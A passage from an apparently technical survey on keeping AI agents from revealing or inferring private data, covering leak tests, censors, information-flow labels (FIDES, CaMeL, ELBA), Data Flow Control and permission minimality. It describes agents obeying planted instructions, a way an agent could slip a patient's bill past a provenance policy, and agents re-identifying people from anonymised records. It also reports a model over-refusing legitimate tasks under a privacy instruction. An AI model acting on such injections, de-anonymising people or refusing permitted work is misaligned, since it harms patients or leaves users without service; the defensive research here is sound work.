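The test then uses what the views leave out. If Dia had any other diagnosis, the second view would list it for the West ward, so the first three question marks must all be diabetes. The fourth must be Dia, Eli or Fay, because the first view lists nobody else on the ward. The test tries all three possibilities, runs the secret query on each completed table, and keeps only the answers that appear every time. All three tables give the same answers here, so the test reports that Dia, Eli and Fay have diabetes. On the East ward, Cho has only asthma in some completed tables and only diabetes in others, so the test reports nothing about Cho.

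Chirkova and Yu first tried a standard method that fills in the table without using what the views leave out, but it missed leaks like this one. They proved that the full test finds every certain leak and raises no false alarms when the views and the secret query are conjunctive and the database's rules belong to a common class for which the chase always stops. The number of tables to try can grow exponentially, and the problem is as hard as conditional containment. *Exact detection of information leakage*, a later version of the work, also focuses on secrets that an adversary can derive with certainty.

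Because the test uses the views' current contents, its result can change with the data. If a West patient is diagnosed with asthma tomorrow, the agent may no longer be able to prove anything about any patient from the same two views. Testing current contents lets the clinic release more than a rule that considered every possible database would. But if the clinic withholds the views only when they would reveal a secret, the agent can learn something from their absence, as it can from an auditor's refusals. Testing the view definitions instead of their contents avoids this.

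### Secrets that become more likely

Miklau and Suciu test the definitions, and they count any change in probability as a disclosure. Their paper is a longer version of one from 2004. It adapts perfect secrecy, Claude Shannon's standard for ciphers, under which an encrypted message tells an eavesdropper nothing about the original. Let S be the secret query and V the views. The secret has perfect privacy if, for every possible answer s and every possible contents v of the views:

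```
P(S = s) = P(S = s, given that V = v)
```

The views must not change the probability of any possible answer. Miklau and Suciu illustrate how strict this requirement is with a table of at most four rows, which could list a clinic's appointments. The doctors are Rao and Lee, and the possible patients are Ana and Ben. Each of the four possible appointments exists with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so there are 16 equally likely tables. The view shows which doctors have appointments, and the secret is which patients have them.

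Ana is the only patient in three of the 16 tables, in which she sees Rao, Lee or both, so the probability that she is the only patient is 3/16. Now suppose the view shows that only Rao has appointments. Three tables remain, because Rao may see Ana, Ben or both. Ana is the only patient in one of them, so the probability rises to 1/3. The view contains no patients' names, but it reveals something about the size of the table, which affects who is likely to be in it.

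If the view shows which doctors see Ben, and the secret is which doctors see Ana, the view reveals nothing about the secret because the two queries depend on different rows. The probability that only Rao sees Ana is 1/4 both before and after seeing the view. Miklau and Suciu call a row critical for a query if removing it from some database changes the answer. They proved that a secret has perfect privacy for every choice of row probabilities exactly when no row is critical for both the secret and a view.

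The theorem implies that agents learn nothing about the secret by colluding if none of their views shares a critical row with it, because their combined views then share none either. A quick version of the test checks whether any part of a view could refer to the same row as any part of the secret. It sometimes raises a false alarm, but Miklau and Suciu consider this rare.

Few useful policies would pass. The average bill depends on Cho's bill, so publishing it would fail the test for Cho. Miklau and Suciu show how widely the failures vary with a table of employees' names, departments and phone numbers:

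| Published | Secret | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| names with departments | departments | total |
| names with departments, and departments with phone numbers | names with phone numbers | partial |
| names | phone numbers | minute |
| names in Management | names in Human Resources | none |

Only the last row meets the standard. In the second row, an agent would have a 25% chance of guessing a colleague's number if each department had four people. That is a serious leak, while the third row reveals almost nothing. Miklau and Suciu therefore also propose measuring the largest proportional rise in the probability of a secret fact, so that an owner could accept small rises.

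### Facts that tend to go together

Miklau and Suciu assume in their calculations that the presence of one row gives no information about the presence of another, which is often false. Diseases can run in families, and a prescription suggests a diagnosis. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) presents Angerona, a system that accounts for such connections. Administrators describe the connections in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities attached.

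A simple case shows what such a system has to calculate. Suppose one in ten patients has diabetes, and doctors prescribe a certain drug to 80% of patients with diabetes and 5% of the others. An agent asks whether Cho takes the drug. If the answer is yes:

```
P(diabetes, given the drug) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05)
                            = 0.08 / 0.125
                            = 64%
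```

The answer would raise the probability that Cho has diabetes from 10% to 64% without stating a diagnosis. If the clinic's limit were 50%, the system would have to refuse whether or not Cho took the drug, so that the refusal didn't reveal which was true.

Such calculations can be very slow in general, so Guarnieri and colleagues give a fast method for a restricted part of ProbLog. In their tests, Angerona scaled to realistic security problems. But its protection depends on its rules, so it would treat the question as harmless if they left out the drug.

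### Refusing and lying

Angerona uses controlled query evaluation, an approach that goes back to a 1983 paper by George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti developed much of the later theory. The approach centers on a program called a censor. Like the auditors of totals, a censor checks whether a new answer would let the user work out a secret, but it handles facts of any kind and keeps a model of what the user knows, including facts the user presumably knew from the start.

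One kind of censor refuses to answer a yes-or-no question if either answer would expose a secret, regardless of which is true. Like a simulatable auditor's refusals, its refusals therefore don't reveal the true answer. Another kind lies by giving the opposite answer whenever the truth would expose a secret, and the user cannot tell that anything was withheld.

A censor that lies must keep its answers consistent. Suppose the clinic has two secrets, that Cho has asthma and that Cho has diabetes. The agent asks whether Cho has at least one of the two, and the censor truthfully answers yes, since this reveals neither secret. The agent then asks whether Cho has diabetes. The censor has no safe answer, because "yes" would reveal the diabetes and "no" would imply the asthma. A censor that can lie but not refuse must therefore also deny that Cho has at least one of the two, and in general it must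 protect every "this or that" combination of its secrets. Biskup and Bonatti also studied censors that can both lie and refuse. Such a censor could answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second.

Lying is even harder in a probabilistic setting. In *Inference-proof Data Filtering for a Probabilistic Setting*, Biskup, Bonatti and colleagues (2017) require the probability of each secret to stay below a small limit. They proved that a method based on refusals is secure and releases as much information as any method in a class they consider reasonable. The natural extension of the lying method is not secure.

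A censor that lies is a poor fit for AI agents, even if its method is secure. An agent acts on what it reads, so a false "no" about Cho's medication could end up in a referral letter or lead to a dangerous prescription. Other agents might also copy the false answer into their notes before anyone noticed. After a refusal, the agent can at least tell that it needs to ask somebody. An agent can also check an answer against emails, documents and other databases that the censor does not control. If it found a prescription for Cho in an email, it would discover the lie and could infer that the censor was hiding something about Cho.

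### What outside knowledge makes impossible

A censor has to know what the user knows, and no privacy method can completely avoid this requirement. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor later proved that no useful database can guarantee this against every kind of outside knowledge.

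In Dwork's example, somebody knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can work out her height by combining this fact with a database that publishes average heights by nationality. This works even if Gross is not in the database, so removing her record would not keep her height private.

In the general argument, any informative answer can serve as a key for decoding a hint about a secret. Suppose the clinic is about to publish a three-digit figure, with every value from 000 to 999 equally likely. Somebody who knows a three-digit secret adds it to the figure and gives the user the last three digits of the sum as a hint. If the figure is 500 and the secret is 742, the hint is 242. The hint alone reveals nothing, because any secret could have produced it. Once the clinic publishes the figure, the user subtracts 500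 from 242, adds 1,000 because the result is negative, and gets 742. The full proof also covers answers with noise.

The proof means that no useful release can be safe against everything a user might already know. It does not mean that every release is dangerous, and such hints rarely exist in so neat a form. Miklau and Suciu found a similar problem with much more ordinary knowledge. Once a user knows how many rows a table has, no secret about the table is perfectly private from any view of it, except in trivial cases where an answer is known in advance. If the clinic has exactly six patients, learning that Ana is one of them leaves only five places for everyone else.

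Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting only what one person's record adds to the answers. In *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019) point out that differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows, and can influence, every record but one, so nobody has to list what the attacker knows. This assumption requires more noise than is needed against most real attackers, and Desfontaines and colleagues study weaker attackers to reduce it. But a guarantee against a weaker attacker holds only if somebody has correctly judged how much the attacker knows.

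### Agents that identify people

That judgement is especially difficult with a language model, because it has learned from a large part of the public web, nobody can list what it knows, and a search tool gives it access to more. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents connect anonymous records to particular people. All the models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

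Ko and colleagues first repeated a well-known study of the Netflix Prize dataset, which contains film ratings without customers' names. They gave an agent a few of one customer's ratings, with errors added, and asked it to find that customer among 1,000 anonymous records. With eight ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time, about as often as the original study's specially designed method. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time. The older method managed 56.0%, or 60.2% when it allowed for date errors as large as those the researchers had added, which is the fairer comparison. The advantage depended on the model, since Claude 4.5 got only 53.3% with two ratings. Two ratings would also be much less revealing in the full dataset, which has nearly half a million customers.

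Three tests used real traces of people's lives, and Ko and colleagues counted a success only when they could confirm the identity:

- From 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, an agent with web access identified 10 people. The researchers had picked histories with many recurring details, so a typical history would be harder.
- From interviews in which scientists described their use of AI, with names and publication titles removed, it identified six people.
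- From 30 ChatGPT conversations with names and addresses masked, it identified one person. That person belonged to the researchers' own group of at most 12 people.

These results show that such identification happens, but not how often it would happen with ordinary data. Ko and colleagues built the InferLink benchmark for a controlled comparison. Each of its 60 cases has two small tables with exactly one person in common. In one version of the task, the user asks an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In another, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables, and in a third, names the person to look for.

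The researchers then added an instruction to protect privacy to the agent's prompt and repeated the tests. The table gives averages as percentages. "Identified" is how often the agent picked out the shared person, and "completed" is how often it finished the user's task.

| Request | Model | Identified | Identified, with instruction | Completed | Completed, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
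| Ordinary question | GPT-5 | 13 | 0 | 87 | 77 |
| Ordinary question | Claude 4.5 | 77 | 7 | 97 | 92 |
| Find anyone in both | GPT-5 | 85 | 0 | 85 | 79 |
| Find anyone in both | Claude 4.5 | 92 | 7 | 98 | 82 |
| Find a named person | GPT-5 | 85 | 2 | 87 | 82 |
| Find a named person | Claude 4.5 | 98 | 3 | 99 | 45 |

The first two rows matter most for least privilege because they cover tasks where nobody had asked the agent to identify anyone. Every task needed both tables, so the agent had to match some records. But with the instruction, Claude 4.5 still completed 92% of the ordinary tasks while identifying far fewer people, which suggests that most of those tasks did not require identifying anyone. When the user named a person, the instruction also led Claude 4.5 to refuse a lot of legitimate work, and its completion rate fell by more than half.

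An instruction in the prompt changes what an agent tends to do, but does not remove the clues from the data it has read. Anyone else who obtained the data could use an agent without that instruction.

### Do the database methods carry over?

Authors writing about agents disagree on how much the older research helps. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) treats inference from combined sources as one of three core problems in deciding what groups of agents may do, and calls it unsolved in the general case. The problem is whether a user who may read each of several sources may also see what an agent concludes from them together. Tallam sees the same question in statistical databases and classified files, but argues that agents make it harder because the agent may choose its sources as it goes, the user may not know which ones contributed, and a neural network combines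 them in a way that nobody has formally specified.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts the comparison with databases in principle, but argues that auditing and added noise do not apply directly to agents. Those methods were designed for statistical queries on a fixed dataset, while an agent reasons in ordinary language about changing results from many tools. Its example is a personal assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that appears in none of them.

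The two positions are compatible, and both papers reject the idea that safe permissions on each tool make the whole task safe. The objection to noise is too broad, though. If one of the agent's tools returns totals with differential privacy, the limit on what those totals reveal about one record holds regardless of what else the agent reads. But there is no equivalent way to add noise to an email or a calendar entry. Even for totals, auditing works less well for agents than noise does, because an auditor with no record that the agent has seen Ben's bill in an email will leave the bill out of its equations.

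Small leaks may grow as agents pass results along. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain in which each agent has its own secret and its output reveals at most ε bits about that secret. They show that the last of N agents reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1) × ε bits about all the secrets. With ten agents and ε = 0.1, the limit is 102.3 bits.

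This limit looks far too high. The paper assumes that the secrets are independent of one another. If the agents' other inputs are also unrelated to the secrets, each agent can pass on no more about earlier secrets than it received, so the total leakage is at most the sum of the individual leaks, which is one bit in this example. But if an agent looks up outside facts connected with the secrets, that condition fails and neither figure is a safe limit. Asif and Amiri found in experiments that leakage grew with the length of the chain, so the whole chain needs a limit even if each agent has one.

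### What survives when nobody can list what the model knows

The guarantee behind a semantic check still holds when a language model combines the answers with what it learned in training, because Wang and colleagues' theorem allows any computation on the answers. But such a model may infer more from the permitted data than the clinic expected.

If Chirkova and Yu's test shows that two views prove Fay's diagnosis, the clinic should change the policy, because the proof holds whatever else an agent knows. But an agent with outside knowledge may still be able to infer a diagnosis when the test finds nothing. On the East ward, for example, an email that mentioned Cho's inhaler might be enough.

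Perfect privacy holds whatever probability the agent gives to each row, but not if the agent knows that some rows are connected. A model learns such connections from medical textbooks. Miklau and Suciu can handle a few known rules, such as that each patient has one id, but leave arbitrary connections between rows as an open problem.

A censor does worst, because its guarantee depends on a correct model of the user. If the model leaves out a fact the agent knows, the censor may release a secret. But if the clinic assumes, to be safe, that the agent knows almost everything, the censor will refuse almost every request. It can still block inferences that someone has described, such as inferring diabetes from the drug.

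Tallam suggests the blunter measure of limiting which sources an agent may combine. The clinic could give the list of names to one agent and the list of diagnoses to another, with no shared memory. Nobody would have to predict what a model would conclude from the two lists, but the separation would also prevent useful work that needs both. It cannot remove what a model learned in training, so an agent must have no access to a dataset that its model could identify from general knowledge.

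Before releasing anything, the clinic could look for such datasets as Ko and colleagues did, by having a capable agent with web access try to identify patients. If the agent succeeds, the release is unsafe. Failure is weaker evidence that the release is safe, because a newer model or a new web page might later make identification possible.

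## How can what an agent reveals be restricted?

A company can restrict what an AI agent reveals by attaching rules to the data the agent reads and applying them to everything the agent makes from that data. Suppose Dr Rao asks the agent to set up a payment plan for Ben, and then to order gloves from an outside supplier. The agent has to read that Ben owes 900, which the policy allows, but the supplier must not find out. Blocking the database query would prevent the agent from setting up the plan, and once the query is answered, the database's checks do not cover what the agent writes in the order. The usual remedy is information-flow control, which tracks data after a program has read it and enforces rules on where it may go.

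### Labels that travel with data

Under information-flow control, each piece of data carries a label, such as a list of the people who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a standard rule for combining such labels, which is that anything made from two pieces of data may go only to people on both lists. In the clinic, the labels might look like this:

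| Data | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Ben's bill | Ben, Dr Rao, the accounts office |
| Dia's bill | Dia, Dr Rao, the accounts office |
| A note comparing the two bills | Dr Rao, the accounts office |
| The supplier's price list | everyone |

Before the agent sends a message, software outside the language model compares the message's label with the list of recipients. The software would let the payment plan go to Ben, but it would block any message that drew on his bill from going to the supplier.

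A second kind of label lists who could have written the data. The list grows when data are combined, because anyone who influenced either piece has influenced the result. Costa and colleagues use these labels to defend against planted instructions, blocking important actions if an untrusted source could have affected the agent's choice.

A result's label also has to cover data that only influenced which result was returned. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either salary, but which one she gets reveals whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. If the result carries the labels of all three salaries, Alice cannot see it.

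AgentCrypt enforces its labels with encryption, so only people on the combined list can decrypt a result. This protects the data even when the agent makes a mistake. If the agent confuses Aron with Aaron and sends a manager the wrong employee's salary, the manager can't read it. In tests, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of 914 scenarios, and the data stayed private in all 914.

Strict labels would block many harmless results, such as the average salary across an industry. Information-flow systems therefore allow declassification, in which an approved procedure gives a result a less restrictive label than its inputs had. AgentCrypt does this with fixed tools that each compute one approved function and attach a label chosen in advance.

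### Rules about combinations of rows

A list of readers doesn't distinguish between quoting Ben's bill and adding it to fifty others, but some policies depend on that difference. Summers and Wu describe a hospital where a physician may read customer profiles and health records, but combine them only if the customer has consented. Access rights cannot express this rule, because they control who may read each table and the physician may read both. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, explains that a data flow policy also covers what a query does with the tables. A view can permit one combination, such as the total for each ward, but the clinic would need another view for every other way of grouping patients.

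Summers and Wu's method, Data Flow Control, sets conditions on provenance, the record of which input rows produced an output row. In the algebra of provenance, a product means that the database matched rows with one another, and a sum means that several rows or matches contributed to the result.

Suppose the clinic has a Wards table that names each ward's manager, and a query returns the manager and total bill for the East ward. The database can match patients with the ward and then add up the bills, or add up the bills first:

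```
Match first:   East·Ana + East·Ben + East·Cho
Add first:     East·(Ana + Ben + Cho)
```

A rule that counted entries would get six for the first record and four for the second. Data Flow Control multiplies out the brackets, which turns the second record into the first. A policy can refer only to this expanded list of matches, so its result does not depend on how the database ran the query.

### A policy for the supplier's report

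Suppose the supplier's discount depends on each ward's income. The clinic's accounts agent may read every bill, and it writes totals to a SupplierReport table that the supplier can see. The clinic wants each total to cover at least three patients. In Summers and Wu's policy language, it could write:

```
SOURCE Patients
SINK SupplierReport
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT Patients.id) >= 3
ON FAIL REMOVE
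```

The policy applies when a query reads from Patients and writes to SupplierReport. It removes any output row that draws on fewer than three patients. The agent then runs this query:

```
INSERT INTO SupplierReport (ward, total)
SELECT ward, SUM(bill) FROM Patients
WHERE age < 55
GROUP BY ward
```

| Output row | Patients behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| East, 1,500 | Ana, Ben, Cho | kept |
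| West, 300 | Eli | removed |

The West total is just Eli's bill, so the policy removes it. A rule on columns would treat the two rows alike. The agent can still read Eli's bill for its own work, because the policy restricts only what goes into the supplier's table.

An agent that followed a planted instruction could get around this version. Having read Ben's bill, it could write the number 900 into the table directly. That command reads nothing from Patients, so the policy would not apply. Adding the word REQUIRED makes the policy reject any row that has no patient behind it. But the agent could then run `SELECT 'East', MAX(900) FROM Patients`, which writes the constant 900 while drawing on all six patients. To prevent this, the clinic also has to specify how the output relates to its sources:

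```
SOURCE REQUIRED Patients
SINK SupplierReport
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT Patients.id) >= 3
       AND SupplierReport.ward = Patients.ward
       AND SupplierReport.total = SUM(Patients.bill)
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Now every patient counted in a row must be on the named ward, and the total must be the sum of their bills. Summers and Wu use similar conditions to stop a tax agent from inventing expenses that match no receipt.

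Even this policy does not control everything the report discloses. The agent could add `bill < 1000` to its query. The East total would then appear only if Ana, Ben and Cho each owed less than 1,000, so a supplier who saw the total and knew about the condition would learn that they did. Provenance shows which rows produced an answer, whereas a semantic check also covers rows that could have changed it. Data Flow Control can therefore approve a query that a semantic check would refuse.

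### Checking provenance without storing it

Some earlier systems recorded the provenance of every answer, which made queries between 20% and 10,000 times slower. Summers and Wu's program, Passant, avoids this by rewriting each query so that it calculates only what the policy needs. Classical query modification adds a condition on the input rows, while Passant usually adds one on the results. For the first version of the supplier policy, the rewritten query amounts to this:

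```
INSERT INTO SupplierReport (ward, total)
SELECT ward, SUM(bill) FROM Patients
WHERE age < 55
GROUP BY ward
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT id) >= 3
```

SQL's HAVING clause tests each group after the database has formed it. For longer queries, Passant attaches a small running value to each row, such as a set of patient ids. The database merges these values as it matches and groups rows, then checks the final value against the policy. This works for counts, sums, maximums and other calculations that can be built from parts. Passant uses slower methods for conditions that mix columns from two tables in a way that can't be split up.

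Summers and Wu tested Passant on five database engines (DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server) with queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business questions. On average, the protected queries took about as long as the originals, and some were faster. On DuckDB, Passant added less than 10% to the running time of every query but one, which contained an EXISTS condition that Passant had to turn into a slower match between tables. Summers and Wu used a policy that never removed a row because they expected such policies to slow queries the most.

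They also compared Passant with language models on 13 TPC-H queries, with 1 to 32 simple policies, such as a limit on the average quantity. Passant was always right and was orders of magnitude faster, while the models did worse as the number of policies grew. But the models saw only the query and the first 100 rows of its result, which may not be enough to calculate an average over the underlying data. In another test, GPT-5.2 checked 1,000 updates against a short list of permitted status changes. It made no mistakes but took about a hundred times as long as Passant.

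Passant can also handle many similar policies at once. If a million patients each set a minimum group size, it needs to check only the largest minimum. But one cautious patient could then block most totals for everyone. Applying each patient's minimum only to results that use that patient's data would be fairer, but Summers and Wu warn that such rules can lead to problems with no known fast solution.

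Data Flow Control does not yet support negation or recursion. For example, it cannot check a query for patients who have no appointment. Researchers have no agreed way to describe the provenance of a row that appears because another is missing. Data Flow Control also checks only one query at a time. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives an example where each answer satisfies a rule on totals, but the answers together reveal one employee's expense.

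The database's record also ends when the answer leaves the database. An agent may then process the answer in Python, save it to a file or put it in a prompt. *Agentic Data Environments* proposes carrying provenance and labels through each of these steps, and *Environment Steering* (2026) begins to apply Data Flow Control to an agent's actions. A rule in *Environment Steering* can use a language model to judge what a text means, but ordinary code determines when the rule applies and checks where the data came from.

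### Tracking values through an agent's plan

Tracking is hardest when data pass through a language model. Suppose the agent reads that Ben owes 900 and then orders nine boxes of gloves. The order doesn't show whether the nine came from the stock list or from Ben's bill, and a filter that searched it for "Ben" or "900" would find nothing. Costa and colleagues therefore give a model's output the labels of everything in its context, because they cannot determine which parts of the context affected it. Under this rule, Rao's agent could not write to the supplier after reading Ben's bill.

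CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the data away from the model that makes the plan. That model sees only the user's request and writes a program before any data arrive. For Rao's request, the program might be:

```
bill = read_bill(patient=2)
plan = payment_plan(bill, months=6)
send_email(to="Ben", body=plan)
send_email(to="supplier", body="Please send 20 boxes of gloves.")
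```

Special software runs the program and records which values depend on which others. The payment plan of 150 a month depends on Ben's bill, so it gets the same label and may go to Ben. The model wrote the order to the supplier before anyone had read the bill, so that order can be sent too. If the program had put `plan` in the supplier's email, the software would have blocked the email. When a task involves free text, a second model that cannot call any tools can read it.

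Many tasks are hard to plan before the agent sees the data, for example when Rao asks it to do whatever an email requests. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to the payment tool without learning the amount, and can still write to the supplier afterwards.

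If the agent needs to know whether Ben owes more than 500, it can ask an isolated model to read the variable and answer only yes or no. FIDES records how little information such an answer can contain, so a policy may let the agent use it more freely. That policy would need to limit the number of questions, or the agent could find the exact bill by repeatedly halving the range.

FIDES offers a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It controls where data go, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, since the agent could take almost no publicly visible action after using a tool that might read secrets.

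### How many tasks agents still complete

Costa and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduce task completion on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
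| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed some of the tasks that the checks blocked for the ordinary agent, except in travel, where the ordinary agent rarely broke a rule and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points. But in these tests FIDES hid data only if it was untrusted, so the results mostly show how stopping planted instructions affects task completion. Keeping secrets could have a quite different effect.

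In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks and compared it with their own system, ELBA. In ELBA, the agent writes short Haskell programs. ELBA checks each program before running it and tracks labels while it runs. The agent can read data and then write another program, and it can have a subagent read sensitive data so that the agent's own label does not change. The table shows how many tasks each system completed.

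| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With policies, CaMeL completed about a third of the tasks it could do without them. ELBA completed more than half of the tasks it could do without policies, but took about three times as long to run. Slack is hard for both systems because, by Costa and colleagues' count, 43% of its tasks require the agent to look at data before deciding what to do. The test is also small, and each system used its own version of the policies.

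None of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against either system, even without policies, because the newer models resisted them. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by forcing ELBA's subagents to obey planted instructions. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none did with them. The policies also reduced the number of tasks that Opus 4.7 completed during these attacks from 523 to 351 out of 735.

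### What an agent stores for later

A system can label an agent's saved results based on the queries that produced them. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) describes a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to produce a list of 12,400 high-value customers. The list contains no incomes, so a memory system that checks only an entry's contents would share it with the marketing agent, which is not allowed to see incomes.

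In Sangaraju and Vissa's design, each saved result carries its lineage, a record of the tables, columns and conditions that produced it. An agent gets the saved result only if it is allowed to see every sensitive column in that record. Otherwise, it has to calculate its own answer from data it is allowed to use. They proved that if the lineage is complete, no agent receives a result based on a column it is forbidden to see.

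In simulations where agents shared results without this check, between 18.8% and 25.5% of requests leaked information. With the check and complete lineage, there were no leaks, as the proof requires, but the share of requests that agents could answer from memory fell from about 96% to about 82%. When the lineage listed only half of the columns used, 10.3% to 16.3% of requests leaked information. The leaks stopped once it listed 75% of the columns in one set of tables and 90% in the other.

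Sangaraju and Vissa also tried the design with an agent that wrote SQL, using a program that extracted the lineage from each query. In a test of only nine requests, four were answered from memory, five needed new queries, and nothing leaked. The program can miss columns behind a view if it doesn't have the view's definition, and it cannot analyze procedures stored in the database. Sangaraju and Vissa limit the risk by treating a result as fully sensitive if the extraction fails. But if the program records the view's name and misses a private column behind it, the extraction appears to have succeeded, so the result could still leak.

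This lineage records columns but not rows, which is the larger problem for the clinic. Every doctor's agent may see the bill column, but for different patients. If Rao's agent saved a note about Ben's bill, another doctor's agent would pass the check and could read the note. The clinic would have to record which patients each note draws on, as Data Flow Control does for query results.

### When labels spread to everything

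The main objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until the agent can release almost nothing, a problem known as label creep. ADEPT had this problem decades ago, and an agent that works for weeks and keeps everything in memory would collect far more labels.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how restrictions spread through groups of agents that passed results to one another. Some tools returned sensitive data, and any agent that received it stayed restricted from then on. The simulation used no language models. It measured the share of tool calls that involved a restricted agent, which shows how far restrictions spread but not how many tasks would fail.

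Labels spread less when agents could send results directly to whoever needed them. When every message went through one central agent, that agent soon collected restrictions and passed them on. Using more agents also helped, but it could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. Labels also spread less when only a few particular agents had the sensitive tools. The clinic could have one agent arrange payment plans and another order supplies. But labels still spread even in the best arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need deliberate release.

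*APPA* (2026) uses temporary copies of the agent to limit the spread of restrictions attached to sensitive data. A copy reads the data, takes on its restrictions and returns only a result in a fixed format, while the original agent continues as before. The system completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way, but missed real flows of data in 3.9% of runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much an output reveals about each input. Estimates like these make an agent more useful, but they remove the guarantee, because a missed flow could carry Ben's bill to the supplier.

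A person could also approve each release, though people who get too many requests tend to approve them without looking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that takes labels and policies into account when it plans. In tests, it usually needed fewer approvals than FIDES and completed a similar number of tasks. Each request also has to reach someone with the right to decide. Zhou and Zhang point out that a bare "yes" from the wrong source could result in a confidential draft being sent outside the company.

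Fixed release procedures need fewer decisions from people, but an agent can combine what they release. If a tool gave the supplier the total bill of any three or more patients, subtracting one total from another could reveal a single patient's bill. The tool would need the same protections against this as a database, such as fixed groups or an auditor.

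## How is the least privilege for a task found?

To find the least privilege for a task, somebody has to work out which data and actions the task needs, then choose the smallest permission that covers them. Row filters, Blockaid and information-flow labels enforce an existing policy, but they cannot check whether it allows more than the task needs. For example, if Dr Rao asks the agent for the total that Rao's patients owe, the task needs only that total, but the clinic's policy lets the agent read the full row for each of those patients.

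### The smallest grant for a known query

Choosing the smallest permission requires a way to compare permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for passing authority between agents, explains that narrowing a permission depends on an ordering of permissions, and that such orderings still differ between fields. Permissions to read data can be ordered by determinacy. A grant G is no larger than a grant H, written G ≤ H, if H determines G, meaning that anyone who has H could work out G.

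For example, a view of every patient's name and bill determines the total of all bills. The total does not determine the individual bills, so the total is the smaller grant. Some grants can't be compared, such as the total and a list of names with wards, because neither determines the other.

If the clinic can grant any view it likes, the least grant for a query Q is simply the answer to Q:

1. The answer to Q is enough for the task, because it determines itself.
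2. Any other grant H that is enough must determine Q, and by the definition above this means that Q ≤ H.

For Rao's question, the least grant is the number 1,800. For a task with several queries, it is the answers to all of them.

This seldom works for agents, because they don't know their queries in advance. *Extracting Database Access-Control Policies From Web Applications* treats a program that sends several queries as "one big query" that returns all their answers. An agent's run could also count as one big query, but nobody could write it down until the agent had read some data and decided what to ask next. A task may also be done in several ways. If Ben's phone number is both in the clinic's records and in an old email, access to either is enough, and neither grant is smaller than the other.

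Even with all the queries known, no algorithm can always tell which of two grants is smaller, because determinacy is undecidable. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) cites a 2003 paper by Fred Schneider that argued that the least privilege is not computable in general.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

Most online services offer a fixed list of scopes and do not let customers define their own views, so an agent has to take one or more scopes from the list. Suppose the clinic's software offers only two scopes, one for names with bills and one for wards with bills, and an agent needs the average bill. Either scope is enough, but neither scope's data can be worked out from the other's, so the list contains no least grant. A scope that showed only the bills would reveal less than either.

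Xu used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often this happens. Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to email, calendars and other business data, has 919 named permissions. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 programming interfaces. Xu treated one set of permissions as smaller than another if it allowed only some of the operations that the other allowed. This is cruder than comparing what each set discloses, since two operations may return the same data, but a program can calculate it exactly from the tables.

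No public record shows which operations real agents need, so Xu built tasks from the tables. A Graph task was a group of 2 to 12 operations whose web addresses began with the same two parts. A Google task consisted of all the methods for one kind of resource, if there were between 2 and 25. For each task, a program listed every set of permissions that was enough for the task, unless a smaller sufficient set could replace it. If the list contained more than one set, the task had no single smallest grant.

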